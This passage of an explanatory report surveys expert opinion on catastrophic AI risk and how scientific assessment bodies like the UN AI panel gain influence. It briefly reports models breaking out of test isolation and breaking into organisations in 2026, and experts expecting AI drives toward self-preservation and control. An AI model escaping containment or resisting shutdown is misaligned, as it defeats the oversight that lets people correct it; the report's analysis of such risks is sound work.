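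정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the paper has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta. Those who work for companies signed in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers. Still, co-authors have to agree on an argument as well as a conclusion, and several of these work for direct competitors. The paper is good evidence that well-informed people in several rival organisations take the scenario seriously. It can't show how many of their colleagues do, because nobody chose the authors to represent the field.

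The letter of October 2026 is narrower. A University of Toronto professor said in *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) that it was a direct response to fears about models breaking out of isolation during tests. The signatories want developers to cut off models capable of cyberattacks from outside networks by default, an international body to set standards for safer ways to connect them, and companies to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually publish them. A researcher could support all three requests without believing that AI might end humanity, so the 463 signatures are evidence of concern about security but reveal little about the signatories' views on extinction.

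### What AI researchers answer when someone asks

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the questions in the 2022 and 2023 surveys in detail. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of the worst outcomes.

The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10 percent, double the figure from a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 percent, because a minority gave much higher numbers. These figures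 also cover futures in which people survive without power over their own affairs, though headlines often report them as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave these outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Roughly 18,000 other people did not reply, and their answers could change that share. There is some evidence that sceptics are more likely to be among them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, didn't take up her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email asking her to do more work.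 She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard, and she criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for nonresponse bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but they couldn't tell whether people who didn't reply held different opinions. The latest survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. Its answers predate the break-ins of 2026 and every model released that year, so they shouldn't be treated as current opinion.

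### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in a question can move experts' forecasts by decades. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people and others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of each.

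| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap was 56 years even in the latest survey. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the question's lead-in may matter, because respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before giving a date for all occupations.

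Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, some respondents were asked for the year in which the chance of machines mastering every task would reach 50 percent, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance by fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, and their answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. The share who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 percent depending on the version of the question, so a newspaper could truthfully report either a minority or a majority.

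These problems affect the level of the forecasts more than the trend. Grace and colleagues used nearly identical questions in 2022 and 2023, and the forecast dates moved earlier under both definitions, then did so again in December 2024. The conclusion that researchers have become more worried and expect faster progress is safer than any single date or percentage.

Researchers give very different answers when the question is open-ended. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk, while 10.6 percent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent jobs. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025), argues that this corrects media hype about extinction.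 She gives no response rate or survey dates, which makes the sample hard to judge.

The result is compatible with AI Impacts' figures. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening, and would appear concerned in one survey and unconcerned in the other. Karanam also counts related fears separately. Another 4 percent of answers were about keeping AI aligned with human values and under control, and 1 percent were about people losing their agency. Even together, these three categories cover at most 8.4 percent of answers, so her main point, that most researchers worry first about what people will do with AI, still holds.

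Broad definitions can also create agreement. In June 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave their ratings anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, severe damage to democracy or privacy, or losses of more than 100 billion dollars, which a single bad hurricane can cause. When the experts had to name their top three concerns, no more than 27 percent chose the same risk.

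### Why researchers who know the same field disagree

Field's survey helps explain the split. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded, again about 10 percent. Of these, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently take a danger seriously and think that others exaggerate it, but campaigners on either side can cite whichever figure supports them.

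Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Others see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The respondents were fairly evenly divided, with 51 percent expecting such drives to emerge and 35 percent thinking that people could always turn off a misbehaving system.

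The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would be a good way to start communicating AI safety. He may be right, but concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. However, the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample knew less than the others about some of the mathematics of machine learning.

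### The case against the warnings

LeCun is the most prominent dissenter. He argues that today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are overrated and heading for a technical dead end, and he has called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of AI's dangers while building it. He took no part in the September 2026 paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă* (2026). He didn't sign the October letter either. He sees the recent break-ins as engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

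If LeCun is right about the dead end, the most extreme dangers will not arise until someone finds a better method. Present systems would still not be safe, since models of the kind he dismisses broke into several organisations in 2026. On those incidents he is closer to the letter's signatories than the coverage suggests. They too described a lapse in standard cybersecurity practices, and argued that stronger isolation could have prevented some of the breaches (*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, 2026). They disagree mainly about what happens next. LeCun expects engineers to fix such faults, while the signatories expect more damaging incidents unless developers change their practices. The signatories also want more research into making models behave predictably.

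Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, consider estimates of the probability of extinction from AI too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the odds. Hinton conceded much of this when he said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. But the risk could still be high, and a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much caution to take. The 1964 committee made such a decision about heart disease when it advised people to assume a causal link that it had not proved.

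In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and regulators limit its use where mistakes are dangerous. Society would then have time to correct problems as they appear. Chan and colleagues' scenario avoids much of this delay because it takes place inside a few AI companies, which don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. The main question is whether research has similar bottlenecks, such as experiments that take months no matter who designs them. Chan and colleagues think the feedback loop could overcome these, but their evidence is preliminary, and much of it comes from companies' measurements of their own work.

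Another group of critics says talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and abuse of workers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American that vague scenarios are a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Other critics point out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI catastrophe one of its main causes. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that she has also written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction, and that the different concerns together support being careful. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly said in 2023 that governments should address future dangers while they deal with immediate ones.

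Neither side has measured whether one worry crowds out another among politicians, where it would matter most. Researchers show little sign of this. The University College London team asked its question after years of headlines about extinction, and most respondents still named more immediate harms. In 2023, more than half of AI Impacts' respondents also thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

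### Which claims command agreement?

Experts broadly agree that AI poses serious risks and that reducing them deserves more research. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found wide support for giving such research higher priority, even though 68 percent of their respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI more likely than bad ones. Only 17 percent of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Specialists outside computer science are also pessimistic about oversight. In a 2026 survey of 350 foreign-policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, only 5 percent expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace with AI by 2035 (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 2026). Brandt and Segal give no response rate, and their respondents are better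 placed to judge governments than AI models.

Experts disagree most clearly about what to do. The most recent evidence is an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 39.2 percent wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the present pace. This is probably the survey that Sandle cited as showing that more than half favour slowing or stopping. Even a random sample this small could miss the true figure by ten percentage points, so the poll can't establish that most researchers hold that view.

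Researchers also differ over the main source of danger. In the same poll, 37.9 percent chose human misuse as the greatest risk of the next decade, 28.2 percent chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4 percent chose AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Among the foreign-policy experts, about 46 percent expected that only a few actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54 percent expected that dozens of states and other groups would, in which case rules for a handful of companies would not be suitable.

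Experts themselves say they don't know the answers to other questions, such as how likely extinction is and whether there will be an intelligence explosion. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for such an explosion is broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them at every task. The estimate rose to 60 percent within thirty years.

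In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about the automation of AI research. Twenty ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about when it might happen. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see the newest systems first but also have a stake in them. Almost all favoured making companies disclose more about their work, but they were divided on whether governments should set red lines.

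## What gives an official scientific body influence, and do the AI panels have it?

Officials often ignore scientific assessments, including some written specifically for them. In 1995, for example, researchers completed the Global Biodiversity Assessment, mainly for the countries that had joined a treaty on biological diversity. Those countries had little interest in the questions the researchers had chosen and largely ignored the assessment.

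The *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both now assess AI for many governments. Whether governments use the findings of either depends partly on how they view the body that produced them.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Information as Influence* (2002) that an assessment changes people's minds or conduct only if they find it salient, credible and legitimate. It is salient if it is relevant to a decision they face, credible if it is scientifically sound, and legitimate if it is fair, which includes taking their values and concerns into account.

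Users judge all three for themselves, so the same report can succeed with some and fail with others. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of an aquifer under the American Great Plains. State officials may trust a peer-reviewed study by the state's geologists, while landowners object that the geologists don't understand local conditions. Most users can't check the science themselves, so they look at who took part, whether the organisation has been right before and whether anyone with a stake in the result influenced it. *Life* magazine, for example, judged the 1964 smoking committee by who had approved its members.

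Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment has to reach a minimum level on all three attributes. A report with excellent science will still have little influence if it answers the wrong question or its users consider it unfair. Meeting all three minimums is difficult because raising one attribute can lower another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will probably be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect political interference. Scientists who work in isolation avoid that suspicion but may fail to address the decisions officials have to make. Inviting more countries makes the process fairer, but the report may become too broad to help any particular user.

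Sometimes all three increase at once. In south-west Nebraska, a local water district and a farm adviser brought together farmers, federal geologists and university economists to build a model of the aquifer. The farmers and water managers supplied the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and the geologists kept their usual peer review. Several districts in Texas had no such ties to scientists, and although their managers were ready to restrict pumping in the late 1990s, they lacked the evidence to persuade the people who had to stop pumping.

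### Expert networks with a shared policy aim

The political scientist Peter Haas attributed influence more to people than to reports. In 1992 he described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Officials unsure what to do turn to these experts for advice, and some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international agencies. Haas had studied the international plan to clean up the Mediterranean, which began in 1975. He found that governments that were wary of the plan at first, including Algeria's, supported it more strongly once ecologists and marine scientists had gained influence in their ministries.

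The two theories have different implications for scientists who want to influence policy. A panel that campaigns for a policy risks its credibility, but in Haas's account a shared aim helps hold the network's members together and guides their work.

AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community, because they disagree about whether people will be able to control advanced systems and whether to slow their development, but a smaller group comes closer. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, and signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the scientists' letter of October 2026. The 1964 smoking committee excluded people who had taken public positions on the issue. A similar rule for AI would exclude Bengio and many other well-known researchers, including some who think the dangers are exaggerated.

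### Can anyone measure the three attributes?

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are more useful for explaining a failure afterwards than for predicting it. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist and vary between issues and over time, but they don't say where the thresholds lie. They also say they found no formula for balancing the three attributes. If a government ignores a report, a researcher can nearly always find one attribute that seems to have fallen short.

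Heink and colleagues argued in 2015 that people who use these terms define them loosely and rarely explain how to measure them. In 2017, Dunn and Laing reported that the policymakers they interviewed cared about whether research was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible. Most of these qualities could count as salience, which supports the complaint that the original terms are too broad to be much use.

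The theory also largely leaves out interests. A government may find an assessment relevant, sound and fair and still reject it because acting on it would be expensive or would help a rival. Since the outcome doesn't show whether an assessment had these three attributes, it is better to look for separate evidence, such as what governments said about a body before it reported, whom they sent to hear it and which of its findings they repeated.

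### Acid rain in the United States and Europe

In 1980, the US Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which spent about half a billion dollars over ten years studying the causes and effects of acid rain. Much of its research was good, but its 1987 interim assessment hurt its reputation because critics thought the summary played down the damage to lakes and forests. Its bigger problem was that members of Congress had to choose between policies before it had finished comparing them. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a law to cut sulphur emissions from power stations, and NAPAP published the final version of its integrated assessment the following year.

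European governments got more practical help. In 1979, they signed a convention with North American governments on cross-border air pollution, and a 1985 treaty set the same 30 percent cut in sulphur for every participating country. For the next treaty, negotiators used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked together. National experts mapped the "critical loads" of their own soils and lakes, the amount of acid they could receive without significant harm. Negotiators could then test a set of cuts to see what each country would pay and which areas would still get too much acid. In 1994, they agreed on different targets for different countries, broadly aiming to close 60 percent of the gap between actual pollution and the critical loads.

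RAINS was salient because it answered questions negotiators were asking. It was also easier to accept as fair, since countries supplied data about their own land and neither bloc controlled the institute. NAPAP had plenty of scientific expertise but didn't deliver the policy comparison while Congress still needed it.

The two cases don't show that a better assessment leads to stronger regulation. In the US, Congress passed a strict law without the final report. In Europe, the first sulphur treaty came before negotiators relied on RAINS, and emissions later fell partly because countries burned less coal and heavy industry collapsed in the east. RAINS most clearly affected how countries divided the cuts.

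### The climate panel in developing countries

When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began in 1988, it prioritized credibility by using peer review and selecting its participants carefully. Scientists from rich countries dominated its early work. Cash and colleagues recount that participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of the scientists and perspectives came from their countries. They were questioning whether the process was fair, a problem that better climate science could not have fixed. The panel later recruited more authors from developing countries. This can improve the science as well as the politics, because local experts may know things that others have missed.

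Governments also approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it harder for them to disown the findings, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, consider it the climate panel's sharpest independence problem. The process would also be far too slow for AI. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations.

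### How the two AI bodies differ

Both AI bodies have avoided line-by-line approval. They differ mainly in who set them up and how much of the world takes part.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Authors | More than 100 experts | 40 members from 37 countries |
| Role of governments | More than 30 countries nominate advisers | General Assembly appoints the members |
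| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them | Opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses |
| Latest main report | February 2026 | July 2026, preliminary |
| US government | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against appointing the members |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

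### The International AI Safety Report

The British government hosted the Bletchley Park summit, the first between governments on AI safety. Participating countries supported a shared review of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. He and his colleagues published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, shortly before the next major summit, in Paris. The second full report came out in February 2026, just before a summit in India. This schedule helps the reports' salience, because ministers receive the evidence when they are about to discuss AI.

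The credibility of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rests on its authors and the breadth of their reading. The report has 220 pages and 1,451 references. A separate Expert Advisory Panel gives governments a formal connection to the work. Its members come from more than 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency. A country that has sent its own expert can't easily claim that it wasn't consulted, and the authors don't need its approval for every sentence.

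Legitimacy is the weakest of the three. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* confirms that Britain commissioned the report and houses its secretariat. More than 150 UN members nominated no one to the advisory panel. Other researchers are preparing a Global South State of AI Safety Report, which Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* lists among several efforts that have mostly proceeded in isolation. The separate project suggests that its researchers see something missing from the British-backed report, though it doesn't prove that they distrust it.

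The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the next one, Bengio confirmed. China, Britain and the EU continued their support. It is unclear whether American officials disliked the content or were withdrawing from international work on AI risk in general. The report didn't depend on US backing, so the practical damage was small. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and a US regulator who wanted to act on the report could no longer cite the US government's endorsement.

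Lawmakers appear to have used the report anyway. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of policy specialists on 23 July 2026. Participants said that Chinese AI law contains the same categories of risk as the international reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. They also said that California's rules for reporting AI incidents draw on the international report and on one the state commissioned. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers can't tell how well placed they were to know. If they were right, the report has so far most clearly influenced how governments classify AI risks, though a government can adopt a classification without accepting anyone's advice about what to do.

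### How the UN panel got its members

The UN panel has a broader mandate than the international report. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and at most two can share a nationality or employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The current co-chairs are Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

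The panel's report lists two members each from Germany, China and the United States, and one each from 34 other countries, including Iran, Israel, Russia, Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis. This broad membership avoids a mistake of the early IPCC, which involved too few scientists from developing countries.

The UN General Assembly adopted the AI panel's founding resolution in August 2025 without a vote. Six months later, the United States insisted on a recorded vote before the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The count doesn't include the other 72 member states. The Inquirer reported that China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

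The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the theory's terms, this is an objection to the panel's legitimacy. The panel had not yet published any evidence for the United States to reject. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, who it said had links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

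Supporters had their own conditions. According to the United Nations account of the debate, Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted the panel to treat helping countries develop and manage AI themselves (capacity-building) as a core issue. Iran asked the panel to listen to developing countries.

### Is the UN panel independent?

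During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, according to Oweke. The two sides could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own. The IPCC, by contrast, has a plenary of member states that decides how to handle conflicts of interest and how to approve reports.

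In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that a separate advisory council could review the experts' annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Dissenting governments could then have recorded objections without changing the text. Under the final resolution, the panel instead presents its report to governments but doesn't need their consent to publish it.

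There was more agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, but Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large US technology firms. They know how companies build and test frontier models, which outsiders often can't observe, but their employers have a financial interest in what the panel concludes. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and members to keep doing so. It doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of members' interests in the first report.

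Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel reports its funding. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund founded with technology wealth, but doesn't give amounts or conditions. They stress that this is not evidence that donors have influenced the findings. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

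The secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. According to Oweke, member states did not want that office to have the job and preferred to draw on the wider UN system. These arrangements give anyone who dislikes a later finding an easy reason to dismiss it, though they don't show that the first report was biased.

### Six weeks, forty authors and one text

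The UN panel's members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half and released it on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva. The speed made the report salient but left little time for review. The 1964 committee spent more than a year on one product and had much more settled research to work with, while the UN panel covered subjects ranging from medicine and farming to cyberattacks.

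At the report's launch, Ressa said that it contained the minimum on which everyone on the panel agreed, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. But the report's disclaimer describes only "a broad consensus among its members" and says that no member has to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Readers therefore can't tell which findings had unanimous support and which had only a majority.

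How the panel reports disagreement matters because of the resolution and the panel's description of its own mission. The panel says its job is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but Tucker and colleagues complain that the report smooths over disagreements. They recommend publishing minority positions, the evidence for each and a standard scale of confidence. The smoking committee similarly ranked its findings. Such a scale would help readers of the UN report, which moves quickly between well-documented harms and dangers that have not yet happened.

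Tucker and colleagues identify a second weakness in the report's sources. The panel warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, yet many of its claims about AI's abilities rely on evidence from companies or groups close to them. There may be little other evidence at present, but the panel could still say how it allowed for the problem, and it loses some credibility by not doing so.

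They also ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much attention when existing systems already cause discrimination and other harms. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The Manushya Foundation, a campaigning group, instead wants the panel to name the ownership and business model of the largest technology companies as its central finding. The panel can't put everyone's preferred topic first, but it could explain how it chose its focus.

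### What governments took from the report in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum for discussing the panel's work, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The United States attended despite its vote in February, but sent a White House adviser instead of a minister. She spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

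The organisers spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The panel's central warning, that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do, was therefore more salient to scientists and campaigners than to the governments it was written to inform.

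The co-chairs' summary reflects the governments' priorities. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, unequal access to the means of building it, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for countries to cooperate. The panel's warning about safeguards is not one of the four. According to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told the Dialogue that his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, but only capacity is clearly among the four areas.

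One phrase in the co-chairs' summary, that countries need "capacity, not access alone", echoes a section of the panel's report, which argues that a country with access to foreign AI may still have no control over how it works. This may be an early case of uptake. But governments had put capacity-building first in the consultations, before they could read the report, so the panel may only have given them better words for something they already wanted.

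Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise were mildly positive about Geneva. Some thought the report had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and more than one saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape international AI policy. Others found the discussion too abstract and doubted the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on particular issues.

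### What each body gains and loses by staying neutral

Bengio told reporters at the launch that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that a report without recommendations could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Some evidence supports them. Forty people, some from countries that are bitter rivals, agreed on a broad text in six weeks, which would have been much harder if they had also had to agree on whom to regulate. Neutrality probably also helped the *International AI Safety Report* keep the support of both China and the EU.

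Neutrality has not kept the support of the United States. American officials objected to the UN having any role in AI, so restrained findings from the UN panel could not have satisfied them. They also withdrew their backing from the *International AI Safety Report*, which has never made policy recommendations. For these two bodies, neutrality seems to have done more to hold a coalition together than to win over a government that opposed the forum.

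The lack of recommendations made the report less salient, as was evident at the same press conference. In June, the US government had forced the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its strongest models worldwide, and it had lifted the order the night before the launch. A journalist asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine models before their release. Both co-chairs replied, in effect, that recommendations were not their job. Ressa pointed out that the report discusses one of the models, but a minister with the journalist's question would have found only facts about that model and no judgement on pre-release examination.

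The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to recommending action on some subjects than on others. It writes that "proactive investment is needed" for languages and cultures that AI serves badly, suggests regional safety institutes, and says that a global fund for AI may help. These are in effect mild recommendations, and they concern capacity, where governments already agree. The panel is most careful about rules for frontier models, where governments are divided and could most use advice.

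The RAINS model estimated what each choice of cuts would cost European negotiators on acid rain and how much damage would remain, without telling them which to make. An AI panel could similarly set out the likely effects of, for example, compulsory testing before release and compulsory reporting of incidents, without choosing between them. This would be harder than for sulphur, where scientists could measure emissions and calculate where the acid would fall. Nobody has a comparable model of how a testing rule would change the chance of an AI disaster. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel has planned a thematic brief on how well existing governance instruments work, which would be a start.

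The *International AI Safety Report* relies on governments to decide what to do with its findings, but there is no particular meeting at which they have to respond. The UN panel has the Dialogue for this purpose. The second phase of the US smoking inquiry was meant to serve a similar purpose but never fully took place, whereas the Dialogue has met once. The Dialogue can't bind anyone, though, and participants in the July meeting noted that its current mandate covers only one more session, due in New York in May 2027. At that session, the panel will present its next annual report, and the Dialogue's co-chairs will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about their priorities.

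## How clear must the causal evidence be, and how clear is it for AI?

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not grade the evidence for each harm on a common scale. Health agencies have used such scales for decades to grade the evidence that an exposure causes a disease. A low grade can still be a good reason to act.

### How health agencies grade a causal claim

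The 1964 smoking committee explained how it judged causes, but later Surgeon General's reports had no fixed terms for stating their conclusions. The 1982 report called smoking "a contributory factor" in kidney cancer and added that this "by no means excludes" a causal role, so readers had to guess whether smoking causes kidney cancer. In 2004, the Surgeon General's office adopted the four levels for classifying causal evidence in the Surgeon General's *Introduction and Approach to Causal Inference*. The National Center for Chronic Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, which prepared the report, restated them in plain language for the public.

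| Evidence | Public version |
|---|---|
| Sufficient to infer a causal relationship | Proven to cause the disease |
| Suggestive but not sufficient | May cause the disease |
| Inadequate to infer that a causal relationship is present or absent | Not enough proof either way |
| Suggestive of no causal relationship | Probably does not cause the disease |

Calling smoking a cause means that the same person would have had a different outcome if they hadn't smoked and nothing else had differed. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one person, so researchers compare smokers with similar people who don't smoke and judge whether some other difference could explain the result.

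Scientists tend to be uncomfortable with the "suggestive" level because they are used to treating anything short of proof as inadequate. The Surgeon General kept "suggestive" separate from "inadequate" because nearly conclusive evidence is very different from hardly any. The 1964 finding on heart disease, which the committee called "not proven", would now probably count as suggestive, meaning that a causal link was more likely than not. The public wording for this level, "may cause", sounds weaker than that and resembles the vague "may be hazardous" that Congress chose for cigarette packs in 1965.

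"Inadequate" covers evidence that is sparse, poor or conflicting. Neither this level nor the other one below "suggestive" establishes that an exposure is safe. The scale has no level for proven absence of harm, because proving that no causal link exists is extremely difficult.

IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, uses a similar scale. Group 1 agents are carcinogenic to humans, Group 2A agents probably are, and Group 2B agents possibly are. Its experts combine studies of people, studies of animals and evidence about how the agent acts in the body. Convincing animal experiments can be enough for Group 2B even without good human studies, according to a summary of the rules in *Revised Preamble for the IARC Monographs* (Schubauer-Berigan, 2019). But if strong evidence shows that the mechanism causing cancer in the animals does not operate in humans, the agent goes into Group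 3, "not classifiable", which also includes everything that fits in no other group.

Group 3 holds 501 of the 1,006 agents in a copy of the 2018 list on the website Certifico, compared with 120 in Group 1. Only one agent was "probably not carcinogenic", and IARC has since dropped that group. A company therefore can't claim that IARC has cleared a product in Group 3.

### What a grade leaves out

A top grade doesn't show how much harm an agent does. IARC described its series as an evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" until its *Preamble* (2019) changed this to the identification of "hazards", which is what the groups had always done. Group 1, the top grade, includes sunlight and etoposide, a drug that treats cancer. *Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* proposes clearer entries, such as "excessive solar radiation" and a note that etoposide can be beneficial. These would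 probably confuse fewer people, though a word like "excessive" refers to the size of the dose, which belongs in an assessment of risk.

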